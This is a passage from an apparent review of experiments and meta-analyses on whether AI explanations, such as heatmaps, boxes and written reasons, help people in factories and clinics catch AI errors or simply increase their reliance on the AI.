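The figures also show that, with boxes, the rate at which participants followed correct verdicts rose from 86% to 93% in the first experiment and from 76% to 91% in the second. The rate at which they overruled wrong verdicts went from 84% to 83% and from 74% to 71%. As in the factory trial by Senoner and colleagues, nearly the whole benefit came from people accepting correct verdicts more often. A lack of AI mistakes doesn't explain the result this time, because the verdict was wrong in a fifth of all trials and the boxes still did not help people catch more of the errors.

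One reason is that boxes can help people catch the AI's false alarms but not its missed faults, where there is nothing to highlight. Participants might even have taken the absence of a box as reassurance, and they passed intact moulds a little faster in the condition with boxes. Their errors on missed faults rose by 2.6 and 7.8 points. Neither increase was significant, but with 30 people per experiment, a real increase of that size could easily go undetected.

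About 18% of the correctly flagged faults had a misplaced box. If people always responded to boxes as they did here, the benefit of correct boxes would outweigh the harm of misplaced ones until more than half were misplaced. People would presumably stop relying on the boxes well before that point. A factory could therefore gain overall from boxes that are often misplaced, although inspectors would miss some faults they would have found without them.

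Chocolate moulds are also an easy case for revealing explanations. Every deviation from smooth chocolate was a fault, so participants could see at once whether a box contained one. Müller and colleagues think this is why false alarms did no harm, unlike in earlier studies with X-rays and luggage scans, where a box can mark something that looks suspicious but is harmless.

### A biased model with revealing heatmaps

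In a randomised trial published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested explanations that could reveal faulty AI advice on 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

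Each clinician assessed two patients without AI and six with an AI's ratings for the three diseases. Some ratings came from a sound model and others from a model the researchers had trained to be biased. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heatmap with each rating and 231 to see the rating alone.

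The heatmaps for the biased models were meant to reveal the bias. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an article from the university's medical centre, Malcom and Smith report that these heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who saw colour on the bones instead of the lungs had good reason to ignore the rating.

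Without AI, clinicians were right in 73% of their assessments. The table adds the published changes to that baseline.

| | Rating alone | Rating and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | 75.9% (+2.9 points) | 77.4% (+4.4 points) |
| Biased model | 61.7% (−11.3 points) | 63.9% (−9.1 points) |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Adding heatmaps recovered 2.2 of those points, which was not a significant improvement, and left clinicians 9 points less accurate than they had been without any AI. The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, reports that the loss came mainly from lower specificity and that the heatmaps did little to prevent it.

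Jabbour told the publication that the team had expected participants to notice such obvious errors and stop relying on the model. In the chocolate experiments, people did notice when a box contained no defect. The results may differ because an intact bar inside the box shows directly that the AI is wrong about that spot, while colour on the ribs shows only that the AI had a bad reason for its rating. The patient may still have pneumonia, so the clinician has to make the diagnosis from the other evidence while the screen shows a high rating for pneumonia.

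A clinician also needs to know what a heatmap means. Someone who takes it as a rough guide to which parts of the image influenced the AI may see colour on the bones as a technical flaw. Jabbour made a similar point to Malcom and Smith, saying that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. The trial does not show whether training would help, because its participants were ordinary users of such a system, not specialists in reading heatmaps.

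Clinicians were 1.5 percentage points more accurate with heatmaps than without them when the model was sound, and 2.2 points more accurate when it was biased. If the heatmaps had mainly persuaded clinicians to agree with the AI, they should have lowered accuracy with the biased model. The differences are small and give no sign that clinicians used the heatmaps to tell the two models apart.

### Wrong advice with a plausible explanation

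In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021), 220 clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, chose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. Each clinician saw five patients without advice and 12 with a recommendation presented as AI output. A panel of five experts judged four of the 12 recommendations to be poor choices.

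The recommendations came with one of four kinds of explanation:

- no explanation
- a placebo, which said only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnosis codes
- four features of the patient's history that had supposedly led to the recommendation
- prescribing rules relevant to the patient, such as preferring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia

Each chosen drug scored 0, 0.5 or 1, based on the panel's ratings. The percentages below are average scores, not the share of clinicians who made the best choice. Without advice, the average was 35.7%.

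| Explanation | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4% | 29.8% |
| Placebo | 35.7% | 31.1% |
| Patient features | 39.7% | 26.2% |
| Prescribing rules | 39.0% | 32.7% |

In the experiment by Jacobs and colleagues, wrong advice lowered clinicians' scores, but the results do not show that explaining the advice with patient features lowered them further. Clinicians scored 35.7% with no advice, 29.8% with wrong advice and no explanation, and 26.2% with wrong advice explained by patient features. The explanation therefore accounts for only 3.6 points of the drop, and the published intervals put the uncertainty in that figure at about 7 points either way. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that explanations can make over-reliance worse, but they emphasise the significant 9.5-point difference between the first and last scores, which combines the effect of the wrong advice with the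 effect of explaining it.

The results suggest that the content of an explanation matters. When the advice was wrong, clinicians scored 6.5 points higher with prescribing rules than with patient features, though this difference was not significant either. The features were facts from the patient's own history, which could make a poor choice look well considered. The rules included reasons to avoid certain drugs, so a clinician could check the recommendation against them. However, nobody measured how plausible the explanations were.

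Clinicians also followed the advice too rarely for explanations to have much influence. The recommendations alone would have scored 66.7%, but clinicians who received them averaged 35.6%, the same as without advice. Even among clinicians who said they knew nothing about machine learning, only 34% of choices matched the recommendation, compared with 5% among those who said they were extremely familiar with it.

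Kayser and colleagues ran a more direct test, because radiologists rated each explanation and some advice came without one. The participants were 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays, and the AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, for each X-ray. They saw the suggestion alone for 20 X-rays, with a Grad-CAM heatmap for 20, with a written explanation for 20, and with both for 20. Each participant worked through the four conditions in random order, and the same classifier made all the suggestions.

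The AI was right on 70% of the X-rays, so each participant saw about 24 mistakes. Written explanations alone led to significant over-reliance. Adding a heatmap reduced the over-reliance, and the combination was the most useful of the three explanation types. A heatmap may help by letting doctors check whether the AI used the area that the text describes.

The quality of the explanation also mattered. Accurate explanations helped when the AI was right but misled people when it was wrong, and inaccurate ones had the opposite effect. Developers who improve explanations without improving the predictions could therefore make the remaining errors harder to catch. Written reasons also misled laypeople in the skin trial by Xu and colleagues, and they can evidently mislead doctors and medical students who know how to read an X-ray.

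### Students and radiographers who changed their minds

The accuracy figures do not show how often an explanation changes a person's decision. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, asked 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers to look for abnormalities in X-rays of arms and hands. For each image, participants first decided alone and then saw a heatmap. After the last image of an examination, they saw the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. The AI performed poorly on these images, giving a correct diagnosis in 12 of the 21 examinations.

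| | Unaided | After the heatmap | After the AI's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, AI right | 44.3% | 40.8% | 57.3% |
| Students, AI wrong | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| Radiographers, AI right | 50.5% | 52.6% | 65.2% |
| Radiographers, AI wrong | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% |

After seeing the heatmap, students said in 23.5% of cases that they had changed their minds, compared with 14.3% for qualified radiographers. After seeing the AI's diagnosis, the figures were 32.7% and 19.3%. Both differences were significant. Students also said more often than radiographers that the AI had made them reconsider a decision they then kept.

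The students changed their minds more often, but this did not help them. When the AI was right, they gained 13.0 points over their unaided accuracy, slightly less than the radiographers' 14.7. When it was wrong, they lost 9.6 points, while the radiographers lost 4.3. This fits the idea that experience helps people choose which advice to accept, although the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy.

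Rainey and colleagues conclude that the heatmap generally lowered accuracy and the diagnosis then raised it again. Their figures support this for students but not for radiographers, who did slightly better after the heatmap when the AI was right. On examinations with an abnormality, the two groups' average accuracy fell from 65.9% to 57.6% after the heatmap, a significant drop. A heatmap without a diagnosis is hard to interpret because colour on a bone could mark either a suspected fracture or the area that led the AI to classify the bone as unfractured.

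The study cannot show what the heatmap adds to the AI's diagnosis, because participants always saw the heatmap first. The last step introduced the AI's diagnosis, but it also asked participants to judge the whole examination after seeing every image in it, whereas earlier steps had asked them to judge single images. Some of the improvement could come from that change. More than 40% of participants used a mobile phone, which may partly explain why their unaided accuracy was close to that of a coin toss.

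### How frequent errors affect vigilance

All these experiments made AI errors common so that there would be enough to study. The AI's advice was wrong in 20% of the chocolate trials, 30% of the X-rays in the study by Kayser and colleagues, a third of the antidepressant recommendations and 43% of the examinations by Rainey and colleagues, compared with 2.5% at Siemens. People who have just caught several AI mistakes are likely to check the next verdict more carefully, so the overruling rates in these experiments are probably higher than they would be at work.

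Explanations that reveal the AI's mistakes may add to this. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, cites two studies in which clinicians trusted an AI less when it explained incorrect advice. Each mistake revealed this way could therefore make people more suspicious of later explanations, including those for correct advice. This would reduce how often people follow the AI's advice and hide some of the benefit that explanations have with a better AI.

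Research on visual search gives another reason to expect less vigilance at work. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and *The message matters*, a study of computer marks on mammograms, notes that this also affects experts. Cancers appear in fewer than 1% of screening cases, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. If an AI missed one cancer in ten, a radiologist would encounter such a miss in fewer than one in 1,000 patients, whereas participants in the chocolate experiments encountered a fault that the AI had missed in one of every ten trials.

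Müller and colleagues acknowledge that two thirds of their moulds were faulty, a much higher share than in most factories, and that people might search differently if faults were rare. They also cite evidence that people are reluctant to stop checking an automated system even when targets are extremely rare. How far vigilance falls may therefore depend on the task, and an experiment with frequent errors is not enough to determine it.

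The mix of errors also affects what people learn from an explanation. In the chocolate experiments, half of the moulds with an empty box had a fault elsewhere, so stopping at the empty box was right half the time. On a line where 1% of boards are defective, the Siemens AI would correctly flag about 93 boards in 10,000 and wrongly flag about 173. If the highlight were in the wrong place on 18% of the defective boards, as in the chocolate experiments, and always looked empty on the good ones, an empty highlight would mean a good board 91% of the time. Inspectors would have good reason to stop there, but they would then be likely to pass some of the 16 or so defective boards that the AI had correctly flagged but highlighted in the wrong place.

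Researchers can keep errors rare for each participant and still study many of them by giving different people different errors. For example, 200 inspectors could each judge 80 boards, and half of the inspectors would see the AI's explanations. The AI would be wrong on two of each inspector's boards, with the errors drawn from a pool of 40, so it would be right 97.5% of the time, as at Siemens. The researchers would get 400 judgements of wrong advice, ten for each error.

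## Ratings of usefulness, trust and confidence

Experiments with known answers and deliberate AI errors need many cases and many participants. It is much easier to show people an explanation and ask whether it was useful, whether they trust the AI and how confident they feel. These ratings can replace the experiments only if they predict how explanations affect people's decisions, and studies that collected both ratings and decisions give mixed results.

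### What researchers usually measure

*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) examined 82 studies in which people, most of them with medical training, evaluated explanations from a working AI. The most common outcome was understanding, measured in 33 studies, followed by trust, in about 30. Twenty-two studies measured how confident people were in their decisions. Only 23 compared people's decisions with the ground truth, and these did not necessarily isolate the effect of the explanation, because the reviewers counted any study of how well people performed with predictions and explanations together.

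The review found only two studies of reliance, which it defined narrowly as willingness to hand control to the machine. Ten more studies measured how much people changed their minds or agreed with the AI, but the reviewers counted these under a different heading.

In 17 of the 33 studies of understanding, researchers relied entirely on participants' own reports. Only two studies included a questionnaire to check what participants thought the AI was doing. People tend to overestimate how well they understand a process or device, which is called the illusion of explanatory depth. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) cites Byrne's warning that this illusion makes self-reported trust and satisfaction poor guides to an explanation's quality.

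The questionnaires are also hard to compare. Most research teams wrote their own, and almost none reused questions from an earlier study, so a trust score of 4 out of 5 may mean different things in different papers. Of the 41 purely quantitative studies, 21 had 16 participants or fewer.

### Rated usefulness and actual influence

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, compared doctors' ratings with their behaviour. They asked 86 intensive-care doctors to treat simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, the doctor chose doses of intravenous fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure.

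Every doctor worked in four conditions, with different patients in each. They saw the patient's data alone or with one of three additions: the doses other doctors had given similar patients, an AI's recommended doses, or those recommended doses with an explanation. The explanation listed the five patient features that contributed most to the AI's classification of the patient. The table shows how far the average doses moved, up or down, from the doses doctors chose when they saw only the patient's data.

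| Added information | Fluid (ml per hour) | Vasopressor (µg per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 (P = 0.872) | 0.04 (P = 0.201) |
| AI recommendation | 90 (P = 0.002) | 0.05 (P = 0.010) |
| AI recommendation and explanation | 85 (P = 0.007) | 0.05 (P = 0.002) |

The AI's recommendations influenced the doctors, but the explanation had no measurable additional effect. The size of the shifts is hard to interpret because a measure that counts movement in either direction would be above zero even if nobody were influenced.

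Doctors rated the explanations low for usefulness, averaging 2.22 out of 5 among trainees and 1.97 among senior doctors. These ratings did not correlate with how closely a doctor's doses matched the explained recommendations. The doctors' attitudes to AI before the experiment also did not predict how closely they followed its recommendations. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that self-reports have doubtful value for evaluating explanations with clinical experts.

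That conclusion is reasonable, but the test behind it is weaker than it looks. A doctor who used the explanation to spot a poor recommendation could rightly call it useful, yet appears to have ignored it. Doctors also appear to follow the explanation closely when they would have chosen the AI's dose anyway. Each doctor saw only about three explained recommendations, so the measure of how closely they followed them was noisy, which makes a correlation harder to detect.

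The study did not measure whether the doses were correct, because doctors do not agree on the right dose for sepsis. A shift towards the AI's dose could have helped or harmed the patient. The results suggest that usefulness ratings do not predict compliance with the AI, but they do not show whether the ratings predict better decisions.

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) could check participants' answers against a correct one, and the participants' ratings tracked performance. Nine sonographers and a junior obstetrician estimated fetal age from ultrasound images of the head. They worked first alone, then with the AI's estimate, and finally with the estimate and an explanation, which showed parts of earlier images that the AI had matched to the new one. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimate and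 to 14.3 with the explanation, though the second drop was not statistically significant.

Clinicians who rated the explanations more helpful improved more between the last two stages. The correlation between rated helpfulness and the change in error was −0.74 (P = 0.014), but with only ten clinicians, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about −0.93 to −0.21.

The AI's accuracy may explain the correlation. Its average error was only 9.4 days, so participants who followed it more closely because of the explanations would probably improve. One participant wrote that the explanations had increased their trust and understanding. Their agreement with the AI rose from 49% of images to 98%, and their error fell by 7.1 days. Another wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". Their agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days. With a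 less accurate AI, the same two reactions could have had the opposite effects on accuracy.

### Confidence without accuracy

Confidence ratings concern the decision itself, but they may not reflect its accuracy. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) cites earlier research in which physicians' confidence was unrelated to their diagnostic accuracy. An experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* found that explanations can raise confidence on their own.

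In that experiment, 27 master's students solved visual puzzles by working out the missing panel of a pattern. They answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a heatmap or a few lines of reasoning from a language model.

| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
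| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer raised accuracy but not confidence, which rose only with the explanation (P = 0.010). The explanation did not raise accuracy, so a researcher who had collected only confidence ratings would have credited it with an improvement and missed the accuracy gain from the AI's answer. The rise in confidence was small, however, and some of it could have come from seeing the same puzzle a third time, since the explanation always came last.

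Other studies show a similar pattern. In the first melanoma study, dermatologists' trust and confidence rose significantly with explanations, but their accuracy did not. The clinicians who estimated fetal age also became slightly more confident in the last stage, without a significant gain in accuracy.

Ratings and accuracy can also agree. In another experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 80 students answered logic questions from the American law school admission test with an AI that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw a language model's explanations gave the highest ratings for understanding, clarity and trust. They were also the most accurate, at 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for students who saw only the AI's answers. But among the other groups, higher ratings did not always go with higher accuracy. Students who saw the AI's probabilities gave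 it a higher average trust score than students who saw explanations written by experts (4.00 versus 3.80), but answered fewer questions correctly (47.0% versus 55.5%).

Higher confidence is an improvement only when the answers are correct. Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, asked 31 medical geneticists to recognise genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. All of them first answered without the AI. Then 18 saw the AI's probabilities, and the other 13 saw the probabilities along with a heatmap and scores for how much the eyes, nose and mouth had influenced the AI's output. The table shows how their answers and confidence, rated on a five-point scale, changed after they saw this information.

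| | Black-box AI | Explained AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, AI right | +19.0 points | +14.6 points |
| Accuracy, AI wrong | −21.3 points | −20.5 points |
| Confidence, AI right | +0.30 | +0.41 |
| Confidence, AI wrong | −0.06 | −0.15 |

When the AI was wrong, the explanations did not keep the geneticists' accuracy from falling, but they may have made the geneticists less sure of their answers. In a clinic, that doubt could be valuable if it led to a genetic test or a second opinion. The differences in confidence are small and come from few people, so this possibility needs testing in a larger trial.

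### What physicians ask for

In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 people about AI diagnoses of chest X-rays. They call all the respondents physicians, although 15% were medical students. They found that 88% of respondents agreed that it is important for an AI to explain its diagnosis, including 64% who strongly agreed.

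The participants then rated eight explanation formats, and the AI's diagnosis with no explanation, from 1 to 5. A box around the suspect area combined with a written report scored highest for understandability, completeness, speed and suitability for practice. The heatmap scored lower than no explanation for both understandability (2.73 against 3.24) and speeding up diagnosis (2.06 against 2.64).

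For each format, participants also judged one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis, and overall they trusted half of the incorrect ones. Even with the format they liked best, 32% of their own diagnoses were false and another 20% were partly false. Participants wanted explanations, but evidently that did not mean they could use them to catch errors.

The survey cannot show whether explanations caused any of this misplaced trust, because Wagner and Schlippe do not separately report how often participants trusted incorrect diagnoses that had no explanation. The ratings were somewhat related to performance, since the unpopular heatmap led to the most false diagnoses. But with only two diagnoses per format, a single difficult X-ray could have produced that result.

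Wagner and Schlippe conclude that heatmaps slow diagnosis down, but they did not time their participants, so their scores for speed are only impressions. Senoner and colleagues did time radiologists and found that they were no slower with heatmaps than without them. The two studies used different heatmaps and tasks, but timing people is a better way to settle the question than asking them for ratings.

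### Explanations that seem helpful to people who are wrong

*Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (Stropeni, Zaccaria and colleagues, 2025) combined ratings and decisions in a single measure. The researchers developed CONVAD, a defect-detection AI that scores an image for named properties, such as "hole" or "surface discontinuity", and bases its prediction mainly on those scores. Its explanation consists of a heatmap and a list of the properties that counted most. The researchers compared CONVAD with AnomalyGPT and Anomaly-OV, which describe defects in free text.

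In an online study, 32 graduate students and researchers looked at product photographs with one system's prediction and explanation. They said whether the prediction seemed correct and whether the explanation was helpful, partly helpful or unhelpful. Stropeni and colleagues classed an explanation as misleading if the participant found it at least partly helpful but misjudged the prediction:

$$\text{Misled} = \frac{\text{responses with a helpful explanation and a wrong judgement}}{\text{all responses}}$$

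The paper describes these as cases where someone trusted a wrong prediction because of the explanation, but the formula also counts people who rejected a correct one. An explanation was "effective" if the participant found it at least partly helpful and judged the prediction correctly. The last column of the table, calculated from the other figures, is the share of wrong judgements among people who found the explanation helpful and gave a definite answer.

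| | Rated fully helpful | Effective | Misled | Wrong when helpful (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnomalyGPT | 33.2% | 33.2% | 18.4% | 36% |
| Anomaly-OV | 59.2% | 60.7% | 11.7% | 16% |
| CONVAD | 55.6% | 73.5% | 3.1% | 4% |

Users rated Anomaly-OV's explanations slightly more helpful than CONVAD's. However, Anomaly-OV's users were almost four times as likely to find an explanation helpful and still be wrong, a difference that helpfulness ratings alone could not have revealed.

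However, the measure does not isolate the effect of the explanation. Someone who accepts every prediction and finds every explanation helpful would be "misled" as often as the AI is wrong, so a system can score well just by making fewer mistakes. The three systems made their own predictions on largely different images, and the researchers did not equalise how often each was wrong. The study also had no group without explanations, so participants might have made some of the same misjudgements without them.

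A randomised trial could include the same two questions. The share of participants who were wrong but found the explanation helpful would then show how much to discount the helpfulness ratings.

### What ratings can and cannot measure

People who rate an explanation usually do not know whether their decision was right or what they would have decided without the explanation. A radiologist who finds a wrong argument convincing has no reason to rate it lower than a sound one. The geneticists in the study by Sümer and colleagues rated the AI's predictions as useful on average whether or not the predictions were correct.

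People's stated views of an AI can also differ from how they use it. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) draws on Lee and See's theory that trust in automation develops from beliefs to attitudes, then intentions, then behaviour, and that these stages may not match. Kraft and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which clinicians relied on AI advice despite being sceptical of it.

Even an accurate measure of trust would not show whether an explanation had improved decisions, because more trust can help only if the AI is reliable enough to justify it.

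Ratings are better suited to predicting whether people will use a system. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* treats trust as a prerequisite for adoption but stresses that it should be appropriate to the system. During the fetal-age study, clinicians' comfort with using such an AI in practice fell from 4.30 to 3.50 out of 5, although the AI had made their estimates much more accurate. A hospital that considered only accuracy could buy a tool that its staff would avoid.

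Comments are often more useful than scores because they can reveal why an explanation fails. One participant in the fetal-age study complained that the heatmaps and boxes "often bore no relationship to the test image". Several intensive-care doctors in the study by Nagendran and colleagues objected that the features in the explanation made no physiological sense. A developer can act on such comments before paying for a trial. Researchers can test whether people understand an explanation by asking them to predict what the AI will do with a new case, instead of asking whether they feel they understand it.

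## What reviews and meta-analyses find

Each experiment on explanations tests one AI, one task and one group of people, so its result may not hold for others. A meta-analysis combines many experiments into an average effect and estimates how much the effect varies between them. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) does this for 33 studies from 27 articles (XAI is short for explainable AI).

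### A small average gain

Haag included only experiments in which people made decisions with a right and a wrong answer, saw the explanation while deciding, and each worked in only one condition. The comparison of explained with black-box AI has 7,706 participants. It combines 68 smaller comparisons, because many experiments tested several explanations against the same black-box group.

Some tasks produce much more varied scores than others, so Haag expressed every effect as a standardised mean difference, Hedges' $g$. Apart from a small correction for small samples, it is

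$$g = \frac{\bar{Y}_{\text{explained}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{black-box}}}{s}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of people's scores. The average effect was 0.09, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.16 (P = 0.02). If people's scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an explanation adds 0.9 points to the average, and the interval runs from 0.1 to 1.6 points. Put another way, if we picked one person at random from each arm, the one with the explanation would have the higher score about 52.5% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

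Compared with no AI, explained AI had a much larger effect of 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76), based on 4,589 participants. On the same scale, that is 5.2 points, and the person with explained AI would do better in about 64% of the pairings. We can't subtract one average from the other because they come from partly different experiments, but most of the benefit evidently comes from the AI's prediction rather than the explanation.

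The effects vary somewhat between comparisons. Haag measured this with $I^2$, the share of the variation in results that goes beyond sampling error. It was 50% for explained AI against black-box AI and 86% for explained AI against no AI. If the 68 comparisons were about equally precise, an $I^2$ of 50% would mean that the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.2, so explanations would have effects between roughly −0.3 and 0.5 in most settings. But five unusual comparisons account for much of this spread. Without them, $I^2$ falls to 15%, while the average barely changes, at 0.10.

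Haag's model treats the 68 comparisons as independent, although comparisons from the same experiment share an AI, a task and often a research team. The interval is therefore probably a little too narrow. Its lower end is only 0.01, so a slightly wider interval could include zero.

### Weaker studies and different kinds of explanation

Haag also rated each study's risk of bias with a standard checklist for randomised trials. The most common problem was that researchers did not say how they assigned people to groups or check that the groups were alike at the start. Other studies excluded participants after assigning them. The table shows the average effect of adding an explanation to black-box AI, by risk of bias and by type of explanation.

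| Group of studies | Average effect ($g$) |
|---|---|
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 |
| Feature attribution | 0.11 |
| Similar examples | 0.07 |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 |

Effects differ significantly by risk of bias (P = 0.02), and Haag concludes that the true effect may be even smaller than 0.09. This is a reasonable suspicion, but only four studies, supplying nine of the 68 comparisons, had a high risk. Without them, the average is 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.15), which is barely different but no longer significant. The "low risk" group is also less strict than it sounds, because Haag included studies whose only problem was the lack of a published plan.

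Feature attribution explanations, such as heatmaps and bar charts, show which parts of the input influenced the prediction. Counterfactuals show what would have to be different for the AI to give another answer. Haag found no significant difference between the types (P = 0.49) and concluded that the type of explanation does not systematically affect performance. The evidence is too weak for such a firm conclusion, because the intervals for examples and counterfactuals extend about 0.2 on either side of the estimate, which is more than twice the overall effect.

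Haag suggests that an explanation helps when its form suits the task. For instance, a counterfactual may help someone exploring how a system works but distract someone who has to classify cases quickly. This idea would explain why no type of explanation works best overall, but the meta-analysis does not test it, because Haag did not rate how well each explanation suited its task.

### From nine articles to 27

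An earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, covered only nine articles. It found that people did better with AI that gave explanations than with no AI, but not significantly better than with AI that gave no explanations. Researchers have often cited this result as evidence that explanations do not improve decisions.

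According to Haag, the effect of explanations was about as small in the earlier analysis as in the new one. As studies accumulated, the estimate mainly became more precise. With a third of the data, an effect of 0.09 would have an interval of roughly −0.04 to 0.22. That interval includes both zero and positive effects, so the nine articles did not show that explanations have no effect. The 27 articles do not show that the effect is useful, since both analyses are consistent with a gain of about one percentage point.

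The larger collection also allowed Haag to compare studies by quality and by type of explanation, which Schemmer and colleagues had not done.

### Explanations as one factor among many

In a broader study, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected 370 effects from 106 experiments that measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and people did with the AI. They also looked for moderators, which are features of an experiment associated with larger or smaller effects.

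Explanations made no significant difference to how well people performed with AI. People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.62 standard deviations when the AI gave explanations and by 0.65 when it did not. In both cases, the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.25 standard deviations with explanations and 0.21 without. Displaying the AI's confidence made no significant difference either. The result did depend on who was better at the task: when people were better, the combination outperformed both, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone.

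This comparison is weaker evidence than Haag's because it is mostly between different experiments. Researchers may add explanations to harder tasks or to less accurate AIs, which could hide a benefit. The comparison is also too imprecise to rule out an effect as small as Haag's. If the two groups of experiments were independent, the difference of −0.03 would have an interval from about −0.2 to 0.14.

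Vaccaro and colleagues nevertheless suggest that researchers may want to study explanations less. They also suspect that the effect of explanations depends on other factors, such as the type of AI, and say they had too few studies to check. Their advice therefore makes sense for anyone hoping that explanations will help everywhere, but it is less convincing for particular settings.

The same team has since reached a different result for generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read papers and extract 1,955 effects from 420 of them. People gained more from AI when it gave an explanation (P = 0.002). But to be included, experiments only had to compare people with and without AI, so many may not have tested the same AI without explanations. The larger gain may therefore come from better predictions or easier tasks. The researchers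 call this part of the analysis exploratory and did not correct for the number of factors they tested.

### Where heatmaps help

Neither Haag nor Vaccaro and colleagues report separate results for heatmaps. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 studies of saliency maps, a term that covers heatmaps, outlines and similar highlights. Of these, 47 compared the maps with no explanation, and Müller counted benefits in 26, no effect in 33 and harm in 14. The counts add up to more than 47 because the maps in one study can help people on some images and harm them on others.

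These counts do not measure how large the effects were. A study with many conditions also has more chances to find a benefit in at least one of them, and only about half of all the studies reported any statistical analysis of people's performance. Müller therefore puts more weight on where the benefits occurred.

Benefits were more common in tasks about the AI than in tasks about the image. In a task about the AI, people might have to predict its answer or find out whether it relies on an irrelevant clue, such as a caption printed on the photograph. A map that highlights the caption shows that the AI relies on it. Müller found the most consistent benefits in tasks like this, because the map shows which parts of the image the AI uses, which is the information people need for these tasks.

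When people have to decide what an image shows, knowing where to look is often not the difficulty. They can recognise everyday objects without help. In one of the harder tasks, estimating the age of a face, people could see the wrinkles, but a coloured patch over them did not show what age they indicated. The maps also did not help people tell similar birds apart, and they made performance worse on images altered to fool the AI. They usually failed to help medical experts classify images, and they did not help specialists recognise mines in sonar images.

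In tasks about the AI, the maps mostly helped when the AI was wrong, but in tasks about the image, they helped only when it was right. In one study of medical experts, heatmaps improved diagnosis when the disease was present but led physicians to see disease in normal images.

One exception is useful for training. People who saw maps as feedback while learning to distinguish similar categories did better on a later test. The maps highlighted features that people could recognise once shown but would not have found themselves.

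For factory inspection, the most important part of the review may be its exclusions. Müller had to exclude studies of people searching for a target, because those studies compared people who had both AI and maps with people who had no AI. The review also covers only maps from real AI systems, which rules out experiments like the one with chocolate moulds, where researchers placed the boxes by hand. But inspectors checking circuit boards and radiologists reading chest X-rays are searching for a target. Müller points to older research on visual inspection in which correct highlights consistently improved performance. The review's discouraging findings on image tasks therefore apply mainly to classifying what is in plain view, and much less to finding a small fault.

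### Three additions from 2026

Marusich and colleagues tested persuasive explanations and found no significant effect on accuracy (P = 0.44), which is consistent with the small average effect. They had predicted that more persuasive explanations would lower accuracy. In exploratory analyses, the more persuasive explanations may have slowed people down and made them worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

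With 80 people for each style, however, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.44 or more. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.09, a trial would need

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{0.09^2} \approx 1{,}900$$

people in each arm. No single experiment of the usual size can confirm or refute an effect that small, which is why a long series of null results can be compatible with a small average gain.

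A November 2026 experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, did find a gain from explanations. 240 people who had bought or assessed used cars judged whether asking prices were reasonable or too high. They saw photographs, technical details and advice from GPT-5.1, a language model that was right about 75% of the cars. Half also got written explanations. Explanations multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 1.16 (95% interval 1.00 to 1.33), and average accuracy rose from about 62.5% to 65.4%. The one-sided P-value was 0.025, so a two-sided test would be on the border of significance.

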